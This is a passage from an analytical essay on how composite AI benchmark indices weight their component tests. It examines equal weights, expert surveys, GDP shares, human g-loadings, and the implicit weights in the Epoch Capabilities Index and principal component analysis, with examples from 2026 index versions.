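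Effective weight measures how closely a test is associated with the index, not how much it contributes to the formula. Removing the narrow test from the two-test index would still leave that test with an effective weight of 0.25 when the tests correlate at 0.5. The measure is therefore better at identifying a component with too little influence than at showing that a component belongs in the index. Effective weights also depend on which systems are ranked. A test that no longer separates the leading models may still separate small models from large ones, so it can have a large effective weight in a ranking of 200 models and a tiny one among the top five.

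The Artificial Analysis index gave a real example in September 2026, when version 4.3 replaced two of the tests in version 4.2 without changing their weights. A harder edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through a computer's command line, replaced an older one at 10%, and AutomationBench-AA, which tests office workflows, replaced a banking test at 5%. GPT-6 Astra led OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 4 points on version 4.2 and by 6 on version 4.3. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 59.1% on the new Terminal-Bench and Sol scored 39.9%. That difference of 19.2 percentage points contributes 1.9 index points, so a test with 10% of the weight accounts for about a third of Astra's lead on version 4.3.

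### What a point is worth

Standardising the scores, as Dawes recommended, deals with unequal spreads, but it assumes that the typical gap between current systems on one test is worth the same as the typical gap on another. Suppose that system A beats system B by 10 points on a test with a standard deviation of 20, and B beats A by 5 points on a test with a standard deviation of 5. With equal weights on the raw scores, A is ahead by 2.5 points. With equal weights on the standardised scores, B is ahead, because its lead is one standard deviation and A's is only half of one. Both methods weight the tests equally, so a reader who wants to know which system is better has to decide what makes gains on different tests equal. The standard deviations will also change as companies release new models, which will change how much a point on each test counts even if the weights stay the same.

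In *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (July 2026), Reynolds argues that adding two scores makes sense only if differences on them have a common interpretation, which he calls commensurability. Putting a legal test and a quantitative test on a scale from 0 to 1 gives their scores the same range, but it doesn't show that an increase of 0.05 is the same amount of improvement on both, and neither does weighting them equally. Reynolds also cites the decision theorists Keeney and Raiffa for the point that weights express preferences over particular ranges, not the importance of a subject in general. We can't say whether speed deserves a 10% weight without knowing what its scale covers. A scale that runs from a slow adult to a fast one needs a different weight from one that runs from a slow adult to a machine a thousand times faster.

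The Elo conversion in the Artificial Analysis index shows how much a choice of range can settle. Under the formula for AA-Briefcase, which divides Elo points by 2,000 before applying a weight of 15%, a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. On a standard Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of head-to-head comparisons. The index also rises by 0.75 points if a model gains:

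- 5 percentage points on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests changes to real open-source software
- 7.5 percentage points on HLE-Diamond, which is 75 more correct answers to its 1,000 difficult questions
- 15 percentage points on GDP.pdf

A model that wins 64% of comparisons on office projects may have improved about as much as one that answers 75 more hard questions, but the formula provides no evidence either way. The equivalence follows from the weights and from the number 2,000, which Artificial Analysis chose. The company keeps the range fixed so that scores stay stable, but reserves the right to change it as models improve so that the scores still distinguish between them.

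Percentages can hide similar choices. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for each objective that a model completes in a workflow, but no credit for the workflow if the model breaks a rule. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% this way, but it completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of workflows. At a weight of 5%, the partial-credit score adds 3.4 points to the index, while the stricter score would add 2.1. Someone who cares about finished work could reasonably prefer the stricter score, and using it would leave the published weight at 5%.

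The AGI Score partly addresses the objection, because full marks in every domain are meant to represent the level of a well-educated adult. This gives the tops of the scales a common meaning, but not the points in between. Half marks for speed and half marks for reasoning each mean getting halfway through a list of tasks, and the length of each list depended on what the designers thought to include. The percentile scale that Burnell and colleagues suggest goes further, because it can describe a gain in any ability as passing another tenth of the human population. Whether that gain is worth as much for every ability is still a matter of judgement.

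### One index through 2026

Artificial Analysis changed its category weights three times between January and October 2026, and the changes show the range of weightings that can be called "equal". In this table, an agent task is one where the model uses tools over many steps, for example to edit files or run programs, instead of giving a single answer. The last column gives the total weight of these tasks across all categories.

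| Version | Agents | Coding | Science | General | Agent tasks in all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | over 25% |
| 4.1 (June) | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% | 50% |
| 4.2 and 4.3 (September) | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 5.0 and 5.0.1 (from October) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 60% |
| 5.0.1 in version 4.3's categories | 20% | 25% | 35% | 20% | 60% |

At launch, version 4.0 weighted its categories equally and used harder tests. VentureBeat reported that the best models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below after the company dropped three tests that leading models had mastered.

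In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 as "a shift toward agentic workloads", and its changelog gives the same reason for the new category weights. The company states its judgement about what matters openly, so readers can decide whether they agree. It also removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because the test no longer separated the best models.

The reasons for the September split are less clear. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2, it said it wanted more realistic tasks and more tests with private questions or answers, which companies can't train their models on. It also wanted to drop GPQA Diamond, a science test that had become saturated. These are reasons for choosing particular tests, but the announcement doesn't explain why the general category should rise from 18% to 30% while coding and science each fall to 20%. The wish for private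 tests accounts for a little of the rise, since AA-Omniscience, whose questions are private, went from 12% to 15%. Most of the rise came from adding GDP.pdf, a public test, at 10%.

The changelog for version 5.0 records a return to four categories weighted 25% each, without explaining why. But the categories had also changed. Artificial Analysis renamed the agents category "knowledge work" and moved GDP.pdf into it from the general category. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, had counted as science, but its replacement, HLE-Diamond, counts as general. If each test in version 5.0.1 were placed in the category that it or its predecessor had in version 4.3, the weights would be unequal, with science at 35%, coding at 25%, and the other two categories at 20% each.

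The equal categories in version 5.0.1 also hide a shift towards agents. Agent tasks made up 40% of version 4.3: the three in the agents category (AA-Briefcase at 15%, GDPval-AA at 10% and AutomationBench-AA at 5%) and Terminal-Bench at 10%. They make up 60% of version 5.0.1: AA-Briefcase at 15%, AutomationBench-AA at 5%, FrontierCode at 15%, Terminal-Bench at 10% and Terminal-Bench-Science at 15%. All of the coding category and most of the science category now consist of tasks where a model may take hundreds of steps. The size of the increase depends on whether SciCode, which had a 10% weight in version 4.3, counts as an agent task. SciCode gives a model one step of a scientific problem at a time and asks for code. Including it would bring the version 4.3 total to 50% and reduce the increase from 20 points to 10. Either way, agent tasks have more weight in version 5.0.1 than in the June version,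 which the company advertised as a move towards them.

The category weights have a modest effect on any one total. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online catalogue of language-model designs, calculated a profile for Mistral Large 4 from its results on the version 5.0 tests: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. These average 26 with equal weights, but would give 27.2 with the June weights and 28.1 with the September weights. A difference of two points can matter among the leading models, since the top six on version 4.3 scored between 47 and 53, with two tied for first.

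Changing the tests can affect the results much more. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 and 50 on version 4.3. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, shows the gap between the best model and the best one with openly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) growing from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 on version 5.0. The report links this to the move from public to private questions and the heavier weighting of agent tasks. Artificial Analysis made both changes at once and also replaced several tests, so we can't tell from the published totals how much each change widened the gap.

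### When equal weights are the least arbitrary choice

Equal weighting isn't neutral, but that doesn't make unequal weights better, and equal weighting may still be the least arbitrary option. Unequal weights also require a list of domains and a scale, and anyone who uses them must defend the ratios between the weights as well. For an index with ten domains, both methods require a contestable decision about the grouping, but unequal weighting also requires choosing nine numbers.

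This reply works only if the grouping doesn't come from the author's own view of the results. Ideally, someone else drew it up beforehand for another purpose. CHC theory meets that test well, because most of the work behind it is older than language models and can't have favoured any of them. An author who used the theory's broad abilities unchanged could answer the objection that they chose a convenient list, but not the objection that some abilities matter more than others.

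Hendrycks and colleagues followed the theory most of the way. They left out physical and sensory abilities because they were assessing minds and not bodies, a reason that doesn't depend on any model's score. Their division of long-term memory into two domains is harder to defend on these grounds. Reynolds, who opposes equal weights, makes the same division because it distinguishes a system that can't store new information from one that can't find what it has stored. That is a good reason to report two scores, but a weaker reason to double the weight of memory. It also draws on a known failing of current AI systems, so it isn't independent of the results as the rest of the list is. The division did at least count against the systems being scored, since merging the two domains would have raised GPT-5's score by 4 points.

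A grouping can be independent and still be wrong for machines. CHC theory describes which abilities correlate in people. Reynolds cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 language models on 12 tests, which found a strong general factor but no interpretable set of narrower abilities beneath it. If models' abilities don't divide as human abilities do, two of the ten domains might measure nearly the same ability in machines while a third covers several unrelated skills. Equal weights would then produce very unequal effective weights. That is a reason to measure effective weights after scoring a good number of systems, but it doesn't by itself provide a better grouping.

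The reply is weaker for the Artificial Analysis index, because the company changed the categories and the weights together. It says it held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches, which is sensible. But it announced the new weights in version 4.2 alongside the leading models' new scores, so an outsider can't tell whether it settled the weights before seeing the scores. Fixing the list of tests in January would have avoided this suspicion but made the index less useful, because by September at least two of the tests no longer separated the best models.

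Replacing tests one for one within fixed categories is a reasonable compromise. The company did this in version 4.3, giving each new test the same weight as the one it replaced. GPT-6 Astra's lead over its predecessor still grew by 2 points, so the method doesn't keep effective weights constant, but nobody could accuse the company of adjusting the nominal weights to get that result.

Reynolds would keep the unweighted average, which he calls "the null model," and recommends that AI companies publish it next to a total weighted according to human intelligence research. Equal weighting did no harm if the two totals are close, but a large gap shows that the system's profile is uneven in a way that matters. The unweighted average is then a point of comparison, much as it was for Wong and colleagues, and the comparison is only as informative as the reasons behind the other weights.

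## Weights from theory, expert judgement and economic value

Reynolds takes his alternative to equal weights from research on human intelligence. An index designer could instead ask experts what matters, or look at what people currently pay for. In each case, critics can examine the reasons for the weights as well as the numbers.

### The centrality prior

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904, and psychologists summarise it with a general factor called g. A test's loading on g is its correlation with that factor. Krakauer notes that g typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human test results and predicts job performance, education and health. Reasoning tests usually have high loadings, and speed tests have lower ones. If an index is meant to measure general intelligence, there is a case for giving more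 weight to the abilities that correlate most strongly with g in people.

Reynolds combines these loadings with a judgement about which abilities the others depend on. Nobody can build up knowledge without storing it, for example, so storage comes early in the causal order. He calls the result a centrality prior:

wᵢ = λg̃ᵢ + μs̃ᵢ, where λ + μ = 1

Here g̃ᵢ is an ability's loading on g divided by the sum of all the loadings, and s̃ᵢ is a score for its place in the causal order, rescaled the same way. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the weights do too. Reynolds lets λ range from 0.6 to 0.9 because he trusts decades of factor analysis more than his own causal judgements, but doesn't want to ignore those judgements. An ability with 12% of the loadings and 8% of the structural scores would get a weight of 10.4% when λ is 0.6 and 11.6% when λ is 0.9.

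He offers one illustrative set of weights. The last two columns show what each domain then contributes to the two models' totals.

| Domain | AGI Score weight | Reynolds's weight | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 10% | 14% | 0 | 9.8 |
| General knowledge | 10% | 13% | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Mathematics | 10% | 13% | 5.2 | 13.0 |
| Reading and writing | 10% | 12% | 7.2 | 12.0 |
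| Working memory | 10% | 12% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Visual processing | 10% | 8% | 0 | 3.2 |
| Auditory processing | 10% | 8% | 0 | 4.8 |
| Long-term memory storage | 10% | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 10% | 7% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Speed | 10% | 6% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **100%** | **29.8** | **63.9** |

GPT-5's total rises from 57 to 63.9 and GPT-4's from 27 to 29.8. GPT-5's rises more because its three best domains all get more weight. Reynolds treats a difference within 5 points between a weighted total and the equal-weight one as harmless, and a difference of more than 10 as a warning. By that rule, GPT-4's difference is harmless and GPT-5's falls between the two thresholds.

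These weights would change a ranking little. Their standard deviation is 2.9 percentage points around an average of 10, so Rozeboom's formula gives an expected correlation of about 0.96 with the unweighted average even if the ten domains were unrelated. The weights matter more when scores are compared with a fixed threshold. Reynolds sketches a scheme for regulators to monitor systems that score above 60% and pass a test of stability. GPT-5 would meet the first condition with his weights but not with equal ones.

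He recommends that evaluators report how the total changes as λ moves from 0.6 to 0.9. But he published only the final weights, not the loadings and structural scores behind them, so outsiders can't calculate how GPT-5's total would change.

### The weight of memory storage

Reynolds objected that equal weights are too lenient on a system that can't store memories, yet he lowered the weight for storage from 10% to 7%. A system with zero for storage and full marks elsewhere would score 90 with equal weights and 93 with his. If it had zero for speed instead, it would score 94 with his weights, only one point more, although he introduced the two failures as fundamentally different. He also writes that under his scheme 95% for speed won't compensate for 40% for storage, but swapping those two scores would raise the total by only about half a point.

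Some of this comes from counting storage and retrieval separately, since together they get 14%, the same as reasoning. That is still less than the 20% they get in the AGI Score.

The rest is harder to explain, because Reynolds describes storage both as one of the domains with high loadings on g and as a foundation for other abilities. Both terms of his formula should therefore raise its weight above 10%. Even with an average structural share of 10%, storage would need a share of the loadings between 5% and 6.7% to end up with a weight of 7%. If the other nine weights kept their proportions, storage would need about 17% of the total weight to bring GPT-5's score back below 57.

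The weights are explicitly provisional, and another researcher could use the same formula to give storage more weight. This flexibility is also a weakness, because the structural scores are judgements that a designer can adjust after seeing the results.

### Human loadings and machines

A loading describes how scores vary across a group of people, and it may not show how important an ability is even for them. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical regularity from g as a single capacity that causes people to do well on many tests. Some psychologists accept only the regularity and think tests correlate because each draws on many small processes, some of which it shares with other tests. If they are right, a high loading shows that a test shares many of these processes with other tests, not that other abilities depend on the one it measures. Reynolds accepts that loadings are only correlations,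 but uses them because the right experiment, damaging one ability and measuring the effect on the rest, would be unethical in people.

The machine data so far don't reproduce the human differences between abilities. In Krakauer's sample of 19 models with results on all five of his core benchmarks, the benchmarks' coefficients on the main dimension range only from 0.44 to 0.46, so weights proportional to them would be about 20% each. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten benchmarks. One factor explains 75% of the variation and every loading is above 0.76, which implies weights of about 9% to 12%, compared with 6% to 14% for Reynolds's weights.

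Ilić and Gignac found a general factor in 591 language models, with an average loading of 0.81. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they had also expected separate factors for fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. But their model had only one other factor, which mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

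Machines' scores may also correlate for reasons that don't apply to people. Krakauer points out that developers train models on overlapping internet text and tune them for known benchmarks, and that later models are better at nearly everything. A general factor in such data could partly reflect release dates.

We can learn little from these results about the weights that Reynolds and Hendrycks dispute. Krakauer's five core benchmarks cover knowledge, science, mathematics and coding, but not storage, hearing or speed. Adding a storage test would not help if every model scored zero on it, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, because a test has no loading when its scores don't vary. Psychologists can estimate a loading for storage only because people differ in how well they remember. The loading estimated from people is therefore the only one available for storage, the ability in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 least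 resembled people.

Human loadings are a reasonable choice for an index whose stated standard is a well-educated adult, but they are weak evidence about how abilities depend on one another in an AI system. Reynolds proposes adding a third term to his formula once researchers can run experiments on AI systems. They could restrict a model's memory or reasoning and measure how far its other scores fall, or strengthen one ability and see whether the whole profile becomes more stable. He would then choose the balance between the three terms by testing which weights best predict performance in use. This would allow the weights to be checked against an outcome, which the human loadings can't provide.

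### Asking experts

None of the AI indices described so far takes its weights from a survey of experts, but designers of social and economic indices often do. The simplest method is budget allocation, in which each expert divides 100 points among the components and the designer averages the results. d'Hombres (2019), in *Step 5*, a set of training slides for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives an example from an index of cities' cultural life. Seventeen experts worked in three groups:

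| Sub-index | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Published weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural vibrancy | 40 | 50 | 40 | 43.3 | 40 |
| Creative economy | 35 | 30 | 40 | 35.0 | 40 |
| Enabling environment | 25 | 20 | 20 | 21.7 | 20 |

The published weights are the third group's allocation, not the average, so even this simple procedure left the designers a choice at the end.

In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed, experts instead compare components two at a time. For each pair, an expert says which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). The table below uses the numbers from d'Hombres's example, with three AI abilities in place of her unnamed indicators. Each cell shows how many times more important the row is than the column.

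| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1 | 1/3 | 5 |
| Reasoning | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Speed | 1/5 | 1/7 | 1 |

The designer can approximate the weights by dividing each entry by its column's total and then averaging across each row. For knowledge, the divided entries are 0.24, 0.23 and 0.38, which average to a weight of 0.28. Reasoning gets 0.64 and speed 0.07. Saaty's exact method uses the matrix's main eigenvector and gives nearly the same result.

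The method can also detect contradictions. This expert thinks reasoning is three times as important as knowledge, and knowledge five times as important as speed. That implies reasoning is 15 times as important as speed, but the expert answered 7, and the scale stops at 9. Saaty's consistency ratio compares the contradictions in a matrix with those in randomly filled ones. It is about 0.06 here, below the usual limit of 0.1. The check requires a longer questionnaire, since n components need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. The ten domains of the AGI Score would need 45, and d'Hombres recommends the method only for fewer than ten components.

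Real answers can be much less consistent. When the Joint Research Centre surveyed 20 of its scientists about the eight indicators of the Technology Achievement Index, which compares countries, the inconsistency of their answers ranged from 1% to 46%. The method also affected the results. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) reports that the indicator for science and engineering students got 18% of the weight by budget allocation and 25% by paired comparisons. South Korea ranked fifth with equal weights, fourth with the budget allocation weights and second with the paired comparison weights.

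### Which experts, and what to ask them

The OECD handbook advises against letting specialists in a single indicator set the weights. For example, biodiversity experts rather than ornithologists should weight a biodiversity index. The same rule would stop vision researchers from deciding how much vision counts in an AI index. For an index that combines economic, social and environmental matters, the handbook argues that the relevant "experts" are ordinary voters, because the weights are a political choice. How far an AI index should reward inventiveness over factual accuracy is also partly a political choice, and machine-learning researchers have no special authority to make it.

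The weights a panel chooses can depend on who is on it. d'Hombres reports that when 42 experts from ten countries gave weights for a poverty assessment tool, the Chinese experts' views on ten of the subcomponents were very different from everyone else's. Designers tend to survey people they can reach. *An Italian Gender Equality Index* (Panebianco, 2025) reports that the domain weights in the European Union's 2025 Gender Equality Index came from a survey of 125 stakeholders of the agency that publishes the index. An AI evaluation company that did the same might survey its customers, whose priorities could differ from the public's.

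Averaging can hide such differences. If half a panel splits its points 80 to 20 and the other half splits them 20 to 80, the average is 50 to 50, which nobody on the panel supports. A designer who reports only the average would appear to have expert backing for equal weights. Publishing the spread of answers would show the disagreement.

Experts may also give points to whatever most urgently needs attention, the OECD handbook warns, even if the designer was asking them something else. In 2025, for example, a panel might have given memory storage a high weight because it was the most obvious gap in AI systems, then lowered that weight once developers had closed the gap.

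Weights are rates of exchange between scores, so asking experts about "importance" is too vague. Conjoint analysis, a method from market research, gets closer to measuring these rates by asking people to choose between whole profiles. For example, an expert might compare two systems that are identical except that one scores 80 for reasoning and 40 for memory, and the other scores 70 and 60. If the expert has no preference, 10 points of reasoning are worth 20 points of memory, so reasoning should have twice the weight. The method needs many respondents and many choices from each, but a designer with only five experts could ask them a few such questions and check whether the answers match the points they allocated.

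Dawes's comparisons are another reason for caution, because formulas built to imitate expert judges predicted outcomes less well than equal weights did. But those judges never stated any weights, so the result isn't direct evidence against panels that do.

### Weights for a profession

Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes six indices for particular fields. The company weights each capability by how often it appears in the field's tasks, using a classification of work activities similar to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. Someone choosing an AI system for a law firm can use weights like these without knowing how much legal knowledge matters to intelligence in general.

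| Capability | Finance | Strategy and operations | Legal | Healthcare | Engineering | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | 25% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Office projects | 30% | 30% | 25% | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 15% | – | 15% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Avoiding made-up answers | 15% | 5% | 15% | 10% | – | – |
| Workflows across business software | 10% | 35% | 5% | 15% | – | – |
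| Long documents or records | 5% | 5% | 10% | 15% | – | 15% |
| Science | – | – | – | – | 20% | – |
| Coding | – | – | – | – | 15% | – |

A buyer can compare these weights with the work in their own office, which is a clear advantage over the weights of a general index. But Artificial Analysis doesn't show how it arrived at them. They are all multiples of 5%, and the company gives no task counts that would let a reader check them.

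Frequency is also an imperfect guide to a task's importance. A hospital may rarely need a model to work out an unusual drug dose, but a mistake could kill someone. In the healthcare index, a model that gains 4 points in medical knowledge can lose 10 points for made-up answers and keep the same overall score. The engineering index gives no separate weight to avoiding made-up answers, although an invented figure for a beam's strength could be dangerous. This ability would be hard to weight by frequency, since practically every task requires it. For a job where some errors have serious consequences, it would make more sense to multiply each task's frequency by the severity of failing at it.

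### Weights from GDP

Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, weights four sectors in its *Vals Index* (2026) by their share of US gross domestic product (GDP): finance and insurance at 8.0%, information at 5.6%, legal services at 1.2%, and accounting and tax preparation at 0.5%. Dividing each share by their sum of 15.3% gives finance 52% of the index, coding (the information sector) 37%, legal work 8% and tax 3%. Within a sector, the tests have equal weights.

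Unlike most weights, these come from official statistics that the company can't adjust to favour a particular model. They also change the result. This table shows three of the leading models in November 2026, with each sector's score rounded to a whole number.

| Model | Finance | Coding | Legal | Tax | GDP weights | Equal sector weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73 | 78 | 26 | 32 | 70.1 | 52.3 |
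| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72 | 77 | 29 | 42 | 69.4 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 73 | 73 | 38 | 55 | 69.2 | 59.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with GDP weights. With equal weights for the four sectors, Gemini 4 Neon would rank first and Fable eighth among the 15 models whose sector results Vals AI lists. Fable is better at coding, while Neon is much better at tax and legal work, which together have only 11% of the GDP weight.

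Vals AI itself calls the approach a "vast oversimplification". The tests match the sectors only loosely. The information sector represents software work, but it also includes broadcasters and telephone companies, while programmers at banks count towards finance. The finance tests cover an analyst's work, such as building models in Excel, but get the weight of the whole finance and insurance sector. The other 85% or so of GDP has no weight.

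Even within the sectors it covers, the index has depended on which tests were available. Vals AI removed legal work in May 2026 because models had saturated the legal test, and brought it back in August with harder tests. The weight of legal work went from about 8% to zero and back within four months, though lawyers' share of the economy had hardly changed.

### When a task becomes cheap

Current output shares are the right weights for estimating the savings from small improvements. If a kind of work makes up 8% of spending and its cost falls by 1%, the economy saves about 0.08%. But automation could cut the cost of some work by 90% or more, and a fall that large would change the shares themselves.

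Suppose an economy spends equal amounts on two kinds of work, and automation reduces the cost of the first to a tenth of what it was. The effect on spending depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch to whatever becomes cheaper. If p is the new cost relative to the old one, the ratio of spending on the first kind of work to spending on the second changes by a factor of

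p^(1 − σ)

With p at 0.1, the results are very different:

| Elasticity (σ) | Ratio of spending, first to second | Share of the automated work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 91% |

Weights based on today's spending shares stay correct as automation makes some work cheaper only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between automated work and other work, is exactly 1. If σ is below 1, buyers can't easily replace one kind of work with the other, so the automated work shrinks as a share of spending and most of the money goes to the work that is still expensive. If σ is above 1, they buy so much more of the cheap work that its share grows.

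The effect on an index can be large. Suppose a system scores 90 on the first kind of work and 30 on the second. With equal shares, its overall score is 60. After the fall in cost, it would be 44 if σ is 0.5 and 85 if σ is 2, without any change in what the system can do. If σ is 0.5, a designer who updated the weights every year would report a decline because the system had made the work it does best cheap. Keeping the old weights would avoid that, but the index would then give the same weight as before to progress at work that no longer costs much.

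Wages are also a flawed measure because they record only what employers pay people. If software took over all tax preparation, that work's share of wages would fall to zero, however many tax returns people still needed. Employers once paid rooms of clerks to do arithmetic by hand, so weights based on wages then would have given arithmetic a substantial share. Today's wages would give it almost none, although people and computers now do far more arithmetic.

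Current shares also give little or no weight to work that is a small part of the economy now but could become important. Research on AI itself is a tiny part of GDP, yet a forecaster who expects AI systems to speed up their own development would want to weight it heavily. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid these difficulties by measuring mental abilities and stating that the AGI Score doesn't directly predict automation. A designer who wants to predict automation would have to estimate how spending will shift between kinds of work, and publish those estimates along with the weights.

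## Weights estimated from the scores

Spending shares, expert surveys and human loadings all come from outside the test results, so critics can ask why they should apply to AI systems. A designer can avoid that question by calculating the weights from the scores themselves. Item response theory, principal component analysis and the "benefit of the doubt" method that Wong and colleagues used all do this. None of them requires anyone to say how much an ability matters, but each has a rule that makes some scores count more than others, and that rule can be harder to see than a list of weights.

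### One scale from overlapping tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the index value, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model should score 50% when C equals D, and the slope determines how quickly the predicted score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

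The tests share one scale because some models take several of them. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1, and model A scores 88% on the older one and 27% on the newer one. By the formula, A's capability is 20 points above the older test's difficulty and 10 points below the newer test's, so the two difficulties are 30 points apart. If model B took only the older test, model C took only the newer one, and both scored 50%, then C is 30 points more capable than B, even though they have no test in common.

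This comparison is accurate only if the link between the tests is accurate. If A's developers had trained it on the older test's questions, and it would otherwise have scored 73%, the true distance between the tests would be 20 points. The comparison between B and C would then be wrong by 10 points, even if neither had been trained on test questions. In practice many models link each pair of tests, so one bad link causes a smaller error.

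Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI's *Overview* listed 41 benchmarks in June 2026, and its *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks and 264 models in September. Epoch AI has since replaced the original least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. For each model's capability, it publishes the average of these values and a 90% interval.

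Ho and colleagues also compared their results with a measure from outside the index, the "time horizons" estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it can complete at a given success rate. The fitted capabilities explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. This is some evidence that the combined score is better than its parts, at least for METR's software tasks. Repeating the check would now require care, because the index's 59 benchmarks include METR's time horizons.

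### The weights inside the Epoch index

Nobody sets the weights in this index, but the fit implies them. The original version chose the values that made the squared gaps between actual and predicted scores as small as possible, with a small penalty on extreme values. To find the weights, suppose that the difficulties and slopes are already known and that only one model's capability remains to be estimated. Call its actual score on a benchmark y and its predicted score p. When C rises by one point, p rises by αp(1 − p). The sum of squared gaps is therefore smallest when

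Σ αp(1 − p)(y − p) = 0

The equation multiplies each gap by αp(1 − p), where α is the benchmark's slope and p is the predicted score. This factor is the weight of one percentage point on that benchmark in the capability estimate. With a slope of 1, the weight is 0.25 when the predicted score is 50% and 0.0475 when it is 95%, so a point on the nearly saturated benchmark counts about a fifth as much.

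This result doesn't hold for the current version, which treats scores near 0% or 100% as less noisy than scores in the middle. Epoch AI gives the standard deviation of a score around its prediction as 2σ√(p(1 − p)), where σ is the benchmark's own noise level. A precise score deserves more weight, so the fit in effect divides each pull by the variance:

αp(1 − p) ÷ [4σ²p(1 − p)] = α ÷ 4σ²

The p(1 − p) factor cancels, so if two benchmarks have the same slope and noise, a point at 95% now counts about as much as a point at 50%.

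A saturated benchmark still has less influence overall, because a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in score near the ceiling. Each score implies a capability, which is the value of C at which the formula would predict that score. The fitted C is roughly a weighted average of these implied values, with weights proportional to α²p²(1 − p)² in the original fit and α²p(1 − p)/σ² in the current one. The table compares benchmarks with the same slope and noise, with the figure for a score of 50% set to 1.

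| Predicted score | Original fit: pull of one point | Original fit: weight in the average | Current fit: pull of one point | Current fit: weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.04 |

These figures are approximations for scores close to their predictions. The current fit is more sensitive when a score is well above a prediction that is already high. If a model was predicted to score 95% but scored 99%, another small gain has nearly five times the effect shown in the table.

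The weights in the average depend on the model as well as the benchmark, so an index like this has no single list of nominal weights that a critic could dispute. A strong model's value depends mostly on difficult tests and a weak model's on easy ones, and the two sets of tests may barely overlap. This is useful for comparing models from different years, but it means that "capability" may refer to school mathematics for one model and software projects for another.

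A steep slope also increases a benchmark's weight. At the same predicted score and noise level, a point on ARC-AGI gets 2.6 times the weight of a point on WeirdML. The slope depends partly on the test's design. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive within a narrow range of capability, while one with a mixture of easy and hard questions is less sensitive over a wider range. The first design produces a steeper slope and so increases the benchmark's weight, even if its designer had no view about how much the subject matters.

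The noise level has an even larger effect, since halving σ gives a data point about four times as much weight. The fit estimates σ from how far models' scores scatter around the predictions of a single axis. If a benchmark measures something real that the axis leaves out, its scores will scatter widely, and the fit will treat the difference as noise. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as "giving more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal", but this is signal about the ability that the benchmarks share, so a good test of an unusual ability would get little weight.

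### Principal components

Principal component analysis makes this preference for shared variation explicit. An analyst usually standardises the scores and then finds the weighted sum of them that varies most across systems, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Its weights, v₁ to vₙ, satisfy

λvᵢ = rᵢ₁v₁ + rᵢ₂v₂ + … + rᵢₙvₙ

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between tests i and j, and λ is the variance of the component. A test gets a high weight if it correlates strongly with other tests that have high weights. If a single ability drives all the scores, this is sensible, because the tests that correlate best with the others are also the best measures of that ability. But the equation contains nothing about importance. A memory test that is unrelated to every other test gets a weight of zero, even if nobody could use a system without a memory.

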